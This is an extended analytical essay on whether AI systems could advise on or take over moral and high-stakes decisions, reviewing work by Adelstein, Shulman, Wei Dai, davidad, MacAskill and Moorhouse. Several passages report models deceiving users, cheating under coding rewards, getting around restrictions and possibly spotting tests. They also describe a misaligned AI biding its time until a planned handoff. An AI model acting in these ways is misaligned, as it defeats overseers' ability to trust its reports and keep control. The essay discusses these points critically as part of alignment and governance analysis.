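Adelstein considers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or approaches to forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. Developers would test the AIs on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers are known or can eventually be checked. They would then put their moral questions to the AIs whose methods had done best.

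Choosing methods by their results on checkable questions replaces the graders' opinions with facts, which is a great advantage over the ladder. But it works only if methods that do better on checkable questions also tend to do better in ethics. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, taking the best of 100 methods gives an expected gain of about 1.25 standard deviations in ethics. If the correlation is zero, the expected gain is zero, and the winning AI will be just as confident. Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because that would require knowing which methods do best in ethics.

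Developers could look for indirect evidence, for example by selecting the methods that perform best in mathematics and checking whether they also perform best at forecasting elections. If skill didn't carry over even that far, there would be little reason to expect it to extend to ethics. If it did, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because such a test can only use fields where mistakes eventually show up.

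Adelstein gives two reasons why ethics might be different. Scientists may succeed mostly by finding simple theories that fit the data, and it isn't clear what counts as data in ethics. It may also be impossible to reach the right moral view without starting from the right intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least lack some of the biases behind bad human intuitions. People often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI might not have that difficulty. He thinks that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what could assure people that AIs had found the right answers.

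He suggests using several methods together and trusting them where they agree. How much this helps depends on whether the methods make their mistakes independently. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time about yes-or-no questions, an answer they all give is 93% likely to be right. If all three took the same view from the same books, it is still only 70% likely. Language models learn that pain is bad from human writing, but developers train them on much the same writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

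### Not knowing what makes philosophy correct

Wei Dai has a more basic worry about all these proposals. People understand fairly well why a valid proof guarantees its conclusion and why a controlled experiment is evidence, but nobody has a comparable account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Without one, a philosopher who grades an AI can't be sure whether she is recognising good reasoning or only reasoning that matches her own department's habits. Dai has compared building AI with almost no professional philosophers on staff to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

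He fears that AI will be badly behaved, but also that an AI sincerely trying to help its users think about their values could gradually lead them to wrong conclusions without either side noticing. He would prefer a pause in AI development. If that is impossible, he thinks AI that is good at high-level strategy might be even more valuable than AI that is good at philosophy, because people are terrible at strategy too. They could ask it what they should be asking, though they would still have to work out whether to trust its answer.

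Dai and Adelstein both point out that philosophy could advance very quickly with AI, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments. That could keep the period of reflection short, but it also means that an AI could go far in the wrong direction before anything in the world corrected it.

A natural reply to Dai is that AI only has to be a better philosopher than whoever would otherwise decide, who will probably be a busy politician or executive. Adelstein similarly says that AIs might get closer to solving ethics than people do, even if they never solve it. This comparison with people is the right one for someone who has to decide this month, and AI doesn't have to be very good to do better. It can point out a factual mistake or a contradiction between a politician's plan and something she said last week, or raise an objection she hadn't thought of, and she can check all of these herself.

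The reply is much weaker if it means that people should accept the AI's final moral conclusions. To know that these were better than a politician's, people would need a way to recognise better conclusions, which Dai says they lack. If every government relies on the same AI, they will also all make its mistakes. Suppose 100 governments would each judge a question correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another, while an AI they all followed would be right 80% of the time. On average, more governments would be right with the AI. But there would be a 20% chance that all of them were wrong, leaving none whose better results might show the others their mistake.

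Advice could also vary too much. Dai has asked what sort of philosophy an AI will offer to the person who owns it. If each leader's AI says what that leader likes to hear, the leaders could all become more sophisticated and more confident while agreeing less.

### Do language models already know what "good" means?

Some people think that AI has made more moral progress than the tests show. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the AI safety researcher known as davidad debated this with a sceptic. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would tend to arrive at because it reflects the structure of the world or of logic. Aliens who learned to calculate areas under curves, for example, would probably arrive at most of the methods human mathematicians use. Davidad thinks that goodness is a natural abstraction, and that at some point between GPT-4 and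 Claude Opus 4.5 the best language models grasped it and stopped merely imitating human values.

If he is right, competence by default is already happening. He thinks this is because the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and correcting them until they fit together. He used to think an AI could easily be superhuman at strategy and hopeless at morality. He still thinks this is possible, but no longer likely.

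The sceptic replied that no human or AI has discovered such a concept. He said people reason tolerably about situations close to their ordinary experience, but their intuitions and theories both fail badly elsewhere. He found that models gave contradictory moral answers depending on how he phrased the question, and that they regularly lied to him or tried to deceive him when he used them for programming. He thought a model could learn what people think is good more easily than what is good, and that its failures would become harder to spot as it got better at learning what people think.

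Davidad agreed that models often deceive their users. He blamed the way companies train them to code, which rewards cheating, and the hostile instructions that many companies give them. He thinks models have grasped goodness as a calculus student grasps differentiation. She still makes mistakes in exams, but not the ones made by a student who doesn't understand, and she gets better with practice. The comparison is helpful, but a teacher can mark a calculus exam, whereas davidad and the sceptic had no answer sheet when they disagreed about abortion. Davidad said that a fetus has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once it could survive outside the womb. The sceptic disputed both the claim about early pregnancy and the importance of survival outside the womb.

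Most of davidad's evidence comes from long conversations with the models. He said that question-and-answer tests couldn't measure their grasp of goodness at all, and that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He acknowledged the obvious problem that his confidence in a natural concept of goodness had returned as a result of talking to language models about it.

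The sceptic thought this was a bad way to find out. People who spend a lot of time with anyone or anything start to absorb its associations and tastes, and to imagine its reactions when they think. He believed this happens to clever people as much as to others. Models also adapt to their users, and people tend to give up if the answers don't make sense to them, so the remaining enthusiasts are likely to have found models that sound like them. Davidad said he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about his own "epistemic integrity", but he thought the risk was worth taking because somebody needed to understand them.

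It is hard to measure whether AI advice improves people's moral judgement. After months of conversation, a user may have more consistent views and better arguments for them, and feel wiser. But he would probably feel much the same if the AI had led him into an elaborate mistake, so asking him whether the advice helped won't distinguish the two cases. It might help more to test whether he has become better at things other people can check, such as predicting events or describing an opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts.

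The two men named some things that would change the sceptic's mind. He wanted to see people reliably solve coordination problems, work out how to bring up children well, and settle a few old moral disputes, such as those over abortion and euthanasia, so that the answers became common knowledge. He said that if morality were like calculus, whole classes of moral problems should have known solutions by now. Davidad answered that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that rights to life and property may be early solutions of the same kind. He predicted that much of the confusion about the classic moral dilemmas would be gone by 2032.

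Agreement by then would be evidence only if it didn't come from persuasion. If most people agree about abortion after discussing it with very convincing AIs for six years, they may have learned the truth, or the AIs may have talked them into a view. The sceptic said the solutions mustn't spread through what he called mass "LLM psychosis". Davidad thought some people, ideally very moral and mentally healthy ones, should stay uninfluenced by language models so that they could judge the results independently. The sceptic wasn't sure how to choose them.

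## Whether people with superhuman advisers would agree and act on the advice

Even if davidad is right and AI advisers become excellent at ethics, people might not take their advice. Adelstein points out in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm. He doubts that we could count on the world to listen if a superintelligent AI now said that eating meat was morally terrible.

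Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill study this problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that a near-best future is a narrow target, so a society can get most things right and still lose most of the value it could have had. People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people with good advice would aim at the best future and agree on what it is.

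### What kind of agreement would be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse look for agreement that is widespread, accurate and motivating, meaning that most people with power would hold the same moral view, the view would be correct, and they would care enough to act on it. If the world united behind a false religion, the agreement would be widespread but not accurate. If everyone rightly accepted that they ought to help strangers but hardly anyone did, the agreement would not be motivating.

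They ask how likely such agreement is under reasonably good conditions, in which humanity survives and no early lock-in limits what people can choose. A surprising number of people who read their drafts were optimistic even about a future under a global dictator. These readers thought he would have a good chance of finding out what is valuable, coming to want it and bringing it about.

People must also want whatever proves to be good, or an adviser who discovers something better cannot redirect them. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes it is the best thing she can do. If she wants the good de dicto, she will switch when she learns that something else is better. If she would carry on anyway, she wants the good *de re*, meaning that she wants a particular thing, which may in fact be good.

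Many philosophers find de dicto motivation, the desire to do what is right whatever that turns out to be, unattractive. A man who rescues his drowning wife because morality recommends it, and not because she is his wife, seems to have the wrong motive. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, reaching one would be a remarkable coincidence unless some people were trying to.

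Self-interest might lead to a good outcome even if few people aim for one. Humanity became rich because people gained by trading with each other, although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. But perhaps nobody would gain from creating happy strangers in another galaxy, and some people might gain from creating digital servants with bad lives.

### Reasons for hope

Much moral disagreement may be about facts. Two people can disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different effects on vulnerable patients. Others share the same principles but disagree because one of them has made a mistake in reasoning. AI should be good at correcting both kinds of error, and if such errors explain most moral disagreement, correcting them would bring people closer to agreement.

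AI could also let people reflect far more. Each person might run billions of simulations of herself thinking for millions of years, from different starting points. Bostrom compared the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy. Perhaps ethics seems so hard because human brains are badly suited to it.

Abundance could lead people to give more to others without any change in their values. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is √x + 0.001y, where x is the number of dollars she spends on herself and y is the number she spends on others. She is most satisfied if she spends the first $250,000 on herself and the rest on others. She would therefore give away nothing if she had $100,000, but more than 99.9% of her money if she had $1 billion.

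Moral views have also improved before. Most people now reject slavery, and even dictators hold elections to look democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord noted that this happened even though, for much of history, very few people were free to think about ethics. He expects people to reach good moral views eventually if they remove the traps and allow enough time.

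### Why good advice might not produce agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI will correct many errors, but they think present agreement makes people's values look more alike than they are. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy because these help with almost any goal. With advanced technology, people could pursue their ultimate goals much more directly. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires. Someone who values the satisfaction of desires might consider that life almost worthless.

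Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressured it to stop. In 1890 its president reported a revelation that Mormons should give up the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People in a world of secure and self-sufficient groups might face much less pressure to conform.

More reflection could drive people apart. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* gives a mathematical version, in which each person's view moves in random steps on a plane. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for 10,000 times as long leaves people 100 times as far apart. When a forum reader questioned the use of a plane, Moorhouse agreed that the choice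 was arbitrary but said that views would separate faster in more dimensions.

The random walk assumes that reasoning has no tendency to pull people towards the same conclusion, but it provides no evidence for that assumption. If each step also removed a tenth of a thinker's remaining error, two thinkers would typically be about three steps apart after 10,000 steps, compared with about 140 without the correction.

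People may also not want to know where reflection leads. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. Similarly, if you suspected that after countless years of thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. An AI could explain the reasoning to you, but you might not accept now an argument that you would accept after a million years of thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

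Abundance has not made today's richest people give away most of their money. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, because the estimate of their giving is rough and they reinvest most of what they earn, so their giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. But the woman in the example above would give away nearly everything at their level of wealth. And as *Beyond Existential Risk* argued, some selfish desires may never be satisfied.

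Altruists might still come to own most resources if they save more than people who want to spend now. But patient people can also be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology. And if people divide up space within a few decades, patient altruists may not have had time to accumulate much.

### Whether past moral progress predicts more

People can easily see history as progress towards their own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends watching the sun set over the sea. Each sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and one thinks how lucky he is to be standing in the right place. Modern people learned their values from the history they are judging, so they would probably approve of its results even if it had gone differently.

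Whether these changes continue depends largely on what caused them. If people became wiser, they may continue to do so. But liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them industrialised first and won the major wars, or because such values suit an economy that needs educated workers. Superintelligence could remove that need. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thought that technology had made decency easier, since a noble in 1526 had much more use for slaves than a rich person has in 2026. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that a trend towards agreement is not enough to defend moral realism without a genuine history of how moral views changed.

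The record is also mixed. There were no factory farms in 1900, and now more than 70 billion land animals a year die in them. Total utilitarians might add that smaller families have prevented a vast number of happy lives. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have over a billion people. There is also some doubt about whether values are converging. Jackson and Medvedev found that over the past 40 years, acceptance of divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia had risen in Western countries but stayed level or fallen in Africa and Asia. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this result but had not checked it.

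Even a reliable cause of past progress might not help with future problems. Women, workers and enslaved people won rights partly by protesting, going on strike and organising. Chickens can't do any of this, companies could design digital minds that never complain, and people who are never created can't object to that.

OscarD, commenting on the forum post *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a summary of the essay, gave two reasons to expect more progress. First, people who are richer and had happier childhoods may have more time and emotional capacity for ethics. Second, although most people will do only what polite society requires, the few who seek moral truth could gradually influence the rest.

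Moorhouse replied that the very rich still have more entertaining things to do than think about ethics, and that the most persuasive moral views may not be the best ones. OscarD answered that truth-seekers would still push society in the right direction unless true views were less persuasive than false ones. This seems right, but it would take many generations, and people might make the largest decisions within one.

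### A dilemma from metaethics

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that widespread, accurate and motivating agreement is unlikely whether moral realism is true or false.

If moral realism is true, moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants, so the correct view could strike most people as very strange. People might then avoid or ignore it. Internalists think sincere moral beliefs always motivate to some degree. If so, people have a reason not to learn truths that would make them give up things they like, much as someone might avoid a lecture on giving to charity. Externalists deny that moral beliefs always motivate. If they are right, people could accept the truth and carry on as before, just as many people agree they should give more to charity but don't.

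A critic could reply that moral truth may compel people as strongly as mathematical truth does. People can accept the proof that there are infinitely many primes whether or not they want it to be true. Similarly, if people notice that an experience is good by having it, those who tried a wide enough range of experiences could discover the same goods and come to want them. *Convergence and Compromise* allows that, under strong forms of moral realism, reflection might create a desire to do good in people who began without one.

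*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites work in moral psychology in which people from different cultures reached similar conclusions when they had the same evidence and ways of reasoning. The paper suggests that reflective AIs might reach those conclusions too if some moral judgements are universally valid. The cited work gives some reason to expect people to agree, but they already have much in common, so it can't show whether they were responding to moral truth or to human nature.

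If realism is false, the gap between morality and motivation is smaller, because what is good for a person to aim at depends on what she wants, or would want after reflection. But people are then less likely to agree. As the section on coherent extrapolated volition described, even one person's reflections could lead her to different conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about how to use a galaxy. They would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best, and on what kind of brain or computer produced it most efficiently. With no fact to guide them, they would be very unlikely to make the same choice. They could agree if there were one correct way to reflect, but an antirealist who accepts that is accepting the kind of objective standard she set out to avoid.

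Some philosophers who tie value to what people would want under ideal conditions disagree about whether those desires would converge. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, quotes Michael Smith's view that people have reason for "some confidence" that fully rational people's desires would converge. It contrasts him with David Sobel, who thinks convergence unlikely but still ties value to such desires.

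The need to cooperate could also produce agreement, even if there are no moral facts. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar features because they face similar problems. Any rational agents who must cooperate to survive, human or AI, could arrive at much the same norms. This is plausible for rules against theft or breaking promises. But two civilisations can respect each other's property and still want completely different things for their own galaxies. The paper's argument also depends on cooperation remaining mutually beneficial, and a superintelligence that can take what it wants may not need anyone's cooperation.

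Some readers expected that, after reflection, they would simply want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared these readers to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. Reflection could change both people enormously. A more modest view is harder to dismiss. Someone may need only a good life for her own community and no atrocities elsewhere, so most of the universe could follow values she doesn't share. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said such views were less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed".

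The antirealist half of the dilemma therefore depends heavily on the target being narrow. Shared human preferences could easily lead people to agree on ending disease, but they are much too vague to select one kind of experience out of trillions. For the same reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the popular idea that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AIs would not. They think anything strong enough to bring humans to such precise agreement would probably bring many other minds to it too.

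### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree may still be able to trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling and Annie can stop littering in return, and both will think the world has improved.

Most people might want a peaceful world of happy and free people, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the utilitarians the other galaxies within reach, about 20 billion by Ord's estimate. If the majority had little use for more than one galaxy, both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine.

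Only some people need the right values for this to work, because they could trade with the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider groups as small as one in a million, which today would be about 8,000 people. Superintelligent negotiators could find bargains that nobody would otherwise notice and write contracts that nobody could break. Groups might also have room to trade because they care about different places, or differ in patience and willingness to take risks. Some could share the same resources. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely route to a near-best future.

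#### Competing for the same galaxies

The Milky Way bargain works because one side is easy to satisfy. If both sides value galaxies linearly, so that twice as many are worth twice as much, every galaxy one side receives is a loss to the other. Very similar groups may have the least to offer each other. For example, two religions that want to fill space with worship of different gods can't share temples, though either might strike a deal with environmentalists.

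Sharing resources brings limited gains. If two groups each own half the galaxies, even a perfect arrangement for sharing them can at most double what each group gets. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups and a way of using the galaxies that all of them considered nearly ideal.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a better kind of bargain for people with linear values. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of simulations of herself at 1,000 and places no value on simulations of anyone else. Everyone also values a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1, whoever owns it. If they act alone, each fills her galaxy with simulations of herself and gets 1,000. If they all create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million.

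This makes weak motivation much less of a problem, because even very selfish people could agree to spend everything on a good they care about only slightly. But each person would still do better by cheating. If 999,999 people kept the agreement, the last could fill her galaxy with copies of herself and get 1,000,999. Voluntary contracts don't easily solve this, because someone could alter her own mind to stop caring about the shared good before anyone asked her to contribute. The article therefore favours widely distributed power combined with governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

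Its conclusions are tentative. People today often seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money would do, and the bargain would not lead such people to give more. What people jointly value might also be bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. A nationalist who values the national good 100 times as much as the universal one would gain more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with all ten billion people.

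#### Concentrated power and bans

Trade can help people with the right values only if they have something to trade. Suppose a tenth of people have those values, and the value of the future is the square root of their share of power, because trade lets a small share achieve a lot. If power is evenly spread, the future is worth √0.1, or about 0.32. If one randomly chosen person rules, there is a one in ten chance that the future is worth 1, and otherwise it is worth 0, so its expected value is 0.1. In practice it would probably be lower, since people who seek absolute power tend to have worse values than average. Moorhouse cautioned that spreading power could also increase the number of people able to do great harm.

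A majority can block trade too. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly. A world government could ban the best possible experiences because most voters find them distasteful.

#### Threats

Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. For example, someone could demand money in exchange for not opening the worst possible factory farm. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose that 99% of resources produce good and 1% go into the worst things that anyone can threaten. If good and bad count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98. If bad counts 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than extinction.

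MacAskill and Moorhouse worked out how trade would turn out under different views of value:

| If the correct view is that | A small share of resources goes into carrying out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness has a ceiling, and ordinary goods can offset bads | A mostly great future is likely | Likely |
| Goodness has a ceiling, but bads count for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
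| Goodness has a ceiling, and no amount of good cancels a bad | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing | Likely |
| Goodness has no ceiling | Uncertain at best | Unlikely, unless other groups can share the same resources |

Preventing threats would therefore matter greatly on several views, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that anyone could do it. Laws against blackmail typically cover threats to harm the victim, but they don't rule out every threat to create something the victim considers terrible. Groups with different values may also not agree on which threats to forbid. When a reader asked whether blackmail would fade if moral realism were true and people became better informed, Forethought replied that it could remain a problem because many people might still not act on the correct view.

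### Five to ten per cent

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer study. An expected value of 10% could mean a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of a worthless one, or the certainty of a future a tenth as good as the best. Adelstein puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten. He now works for Forethought and says that its essays on the subject changed his mind about what to work on.

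MacAskill's estimate sets aside futures with suffering on a vast scale, which he called "a big caveat". *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly criticizes the essay's series for modeling the value of the future as a product of factors between zero and one, which can never be negative, even though humanity could spread suffering wildlife or mistreat digital minds.

A low percentage also doesn't mean a miserable future. Moorhouse pointed out that a world without any of today's suffering might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joy and freedom would still be real. One reader of the discussion thread concluded that people should keep improving the society they have, since by the paper's estimate they will probably miss the best future anyway.

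Deferral should be judged against what people would achieve by deciding now. A future worth 10% of the maximum is disappointing, but today's governments might do worse, since they have the same selfish motives and make the same threats, with poorer advice. The 10% estimate is a reason not to assume that good advice will be enough, but it doesn't support settling the galaxies early.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an example to answer an apparent argument for seizing power, that if nobody else will ever share your values, you can get the future you want only by controlling more of it. Suppose someone works all her life to increase her power a hundredfold, from a billionth of the world's total. By her own standards, this might raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth of the maximum to a millionth. But if many kinds of minds would converge, and the future is worth 10% of the maximum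 given survival, she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000.

Shulman argued in a comment on the series that people should give most weight to the possibility of convergence, in which better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would reliably lead people to the best outcome. In that case, preventing one permanent dictatorship run on whim could save nearly all of that outcome's value. If value is instead so fragile that humanity is heading for a ten-billionth of the best outcome, a tenfold improvement still leaves it with a billionth. Even with only a 1% chance that he is right about convergence, the expected gain from preventing the dictatorship would be larger than the gain from the tenfold improvement, provided that the best future is equally valuable in both cases.

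## Handing decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality

If people would probably ignore good moral advice, one response is to let the adviser decide. Adelstein draws this conclusion in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, where he argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect. He mainly addresses whether to do this, not when, and doesn't think current AIs are ready.

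Adelstein points out that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that each generation eventually leaves everything to the next. AIs could gain authority in similar ways. Voters might elect one, an arrangement called "President Claude" in a Forethought podcast with Adelstein. Governments might give digital minds the vote, and they could soon outnumber all other voters. Or rival groups might agree to let a wise AI settle their moral disagreements, because each expects the AI to side with them.

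### Virtue, intelligence and speed

Adelstein expects AIs to become better decision-makers than people in three respects. The first is virtue. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, whereas developers can train AIs directly for compassion and honesty. He thinks current models are already kinder and more reflective than most people, and if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. This is the weakest part of his case. We can infer from a model's kind answers that its training rewarded them, but not how it would use power. Developers and outside testers have recently caught advanced models deceiving people and getting around restrictions.

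The second is intelligence. Even a very kind ruler might not know how to divide space without wasting most of it on competition, or how to stop a small group from threatening a civilisation spread across galaxies.

The third is speed, since some threats may develop faster than any person can respond. That is a good reason to let AI run certain defences, but not to hurry a decision about distant galaxies, because we would lose almost nothing by waiting another year.

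### Why advice might not be enough

People could instead stay in charge and consult the AI. Adelstein accepts this as a temporary arrangement, but he thinks that keeping it in the long run would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also expects people to resist the advice they most need, because they will already have made the changes they don't mind making. They might, for example, ignore an AI's advice to take wild animal suffering seriously.

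The chess comparison overlooks the purpose of a veto, which is to stop harmful proposals. Suppose an AI judges 90% of proposals correctly, a president who can veto the ones it approves judges 60% correctly, their mistakes are independent, and half of all proposals are good. The president will then block six good proposals for every bad one. That would ruin a game of chess, but it might be acceptable in government if a blocked proposal can be made again the next year and a bad one would do permanent harm. The veto is worth keeping if letting a bad proposal through does more than six times as much harm as blocking a good one. Adelstein's strongest answer is that people might block the good proposals forever.

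### How much could a handoff gain?

Adelstein ranks three kinds of future. In an optimal world, resources serve the right moral values. In a compromise world, they serve a compromise among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, no particular set of moral values directs them, which he thinks is roughly how things are now. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world, or less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

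He also guesses that a well-executed handoff would produce the optimal world if moral realism is true and the compromise world if it is false, and that continued human control would produce the unguided world.

The argument depends mostly on these gaps. If a failed handoff is worth 0, a handoff needs only a 1% chance of producing an optimal world to match an unguided world worth 1. If failure could be as bad as the optimal world is good, the handoff needs at least a 50.5% chance of success. MacAskill's estimate that a surviving humanity will achieve 5–10% of what is possible would also considerably raise the required chance of success.

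Large gaps in value between these worlds are also a reason for patience. If waiting 20 years raised the chance of an optimal world from 50% to 60%, it would add 10 units of expected value, more than ten times the value of an unguided world. So even someone who accepts Adelstein's ranking should care much more about whether the handoff goes well than about how soon it happens.

### A parliament of moral theories

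If there are no moral facts, Adelstein wants the AI to act as a parliament would if its members held the views people would reach after ideal reflection. In his example, 50% of the members are totalists, 30% hold a person-affecting view and 20% are critical-level theorists. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. On a simple person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who will exist anyway matters, so there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. Critical-level theorists add up welfare after subtracting a threshold for each new life.

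Suppose the parliament has 100 galaxies and three possible uses for each. It could create a trillion minds with a welfare of 2, or 60 billion minds with a welfare of 30. It could also use one galaxy to raise the welfare of ten billion living people by 20 each, but they would have no use for a second. If the critical level is 10, one galaxy has the following value under each theory, in billions of units.

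| Use of the galaxy | Totalism | Person-affecting view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion minds at 2 | 2,000 | 0 | −8,000 |
| 60 billion minds at 30 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Better lives for people now alive | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If each group controls galaxies in proportion to its seats, the totalists fill 50 of them with barely happy minds. The critical-level theorists consider the result far worse than empty space, and 29 of the person-affecting group's 30 galaxies go unused. A better bargain gives one galaxy to living people and fills the other 99 with very happy minds. The totalists then get 89% of their maximum, compared with 68% under the division by seats. The critical-level theorists get 99% of theirs, and the person-affecting group still gets everything it wants.

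This supports Adelstein's view that a compromise could be much better than letting each group act separately. But he doesn't give the parliament a voting rule, and the rule could matter as much as the number of seats. Once living people have their galaxy, the person-affecting members have no reason to care about the other 99. If they abstain, the totalists win by 50 votes to 20 and fill all 99 with barely happy minds.

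The AI would also have to work out who deserves how many seats. One reader of the essay doubted that anyone has good enough data about people's values, saying that others keep telling him why he voted for Brexit and are always wrong. Another suggested a census of values, but a census would record what people think now, and the parliament is supposed to represent what they would think after reflection. The AI would have to predict that, which brings back the problems of coherent extrapolated volition.

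### Could anyone check the six conditions?

Adelstein lists six things people should look for before they hand over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What he wants to see | Could people check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden schemes | Not reliably |
| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, and great skill at finding it | Only through the opinions of philosophers |
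| Openness to change | Values that respond to new evidence and don't lock themselves in | In part |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Largely, and he says current AIs fail |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority before the AI makes most decisions | In some fields, such as mathematics |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, then a period of joint high-stakes ones | Only the early stages |

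As evidence of alignment, he would accept consistently good behaviour in important situations where the AI could have misbehaved, or research into its internal workings that revealed its motives. Behaviour alone is limited evidence. If an AI behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, people can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 similar situations. But a handoff differs from the trials because it offers the AI far more power than any trial could. The AI may also be able to tell when people are testing it.

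Adelstein expects people to learn fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment. One of his reasons is that a misaligned superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone, so if people are still in control, the AI is probably aligned. This inference is much weaker if people have announced a planned handoff, because a misaligned AI that expected to receive power peacefully would have a strong reason to wait.

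Philosophical aptitude is hard to verify, for the reasons given in the section on AI advisers. A related danger, raised on the Forethought podcast, is that people might reject moral reasoning because its conclusions seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. Adelstein wants an AI that sometimes disagrees with people about morality, but when it does, they may not be able to tell whether it has discovered something or made a mistake.

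One reader asked what would happen if an AI aligned with human values discovered that those values were wrong. If it kept them, it would not be open to change, but if it dropped them, it might look misaligned to its developers. Developers can check that an AI resists obviously bad arguments and gives the same answer when they reword a question, but they can't easily check that it changed its mind about population ethics for a good reason.

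James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, described AI models that keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. He thinks this makes it much harder for tests to rule out dangerous abilities. It could also weaken Adelstein's test. An AI might run a company well with ordinary computing power, then reach conclusions nobody has seen before when a government gives it 10,000 times as much computing power to think about the galaxies.

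Nobody today could responsibly certify that an AI meets these conditions. This doesn't refute Adelstein's proposal, which allows people to wait and to hand over authority gradually, but it does count against his wariness of efforts to make it harder for AI to make government decisions. He is wary of them because they reduce the chance of a handoff. Until people can check the conditions, those obstacles are useful, because AIs could otherwise gain authority gradually without anyone having checked them. Adelstein expects that even a gradual handoff would include some deliberate steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, where people could stop and check.

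### Votes for digital minds

One objection to a handoff is that it would take political power away from humans. Adelstein answers that keeping humans in power might disenfranchise far more beings, because almost everyone in the future is likely to be digital. If digital minds have interests that matter, ordinary liberal principles seem to support giving them political rights, and they would eventually outvote humans.

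But protecting someone's interests doesn't always require giving them a vote. Adelstein himself mentions that children can't vote and few people object. A law could forbid cruelty to digital minds without letting them choose the government. That protection could be lost if voters stopped caring about it, which is some reason to give digital minds votes. But doing so raises the same copying problem as coherent extrapolated volition, since a company could create billions of loyal voters overnight.

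One reader thought this problem was fatal. Owners can rewrite an AI's mind in a way that nobody can rewrite a human's, so they could capture every institution that AIs control. Adelstein replied that AIs controlled by giant corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could make its AIs truly virtuous, wait until they had power, and then change them. If somebody has a 0.1% chance each year of gaining that kind of access, the chance that it happens within 1,000 years is 63%.

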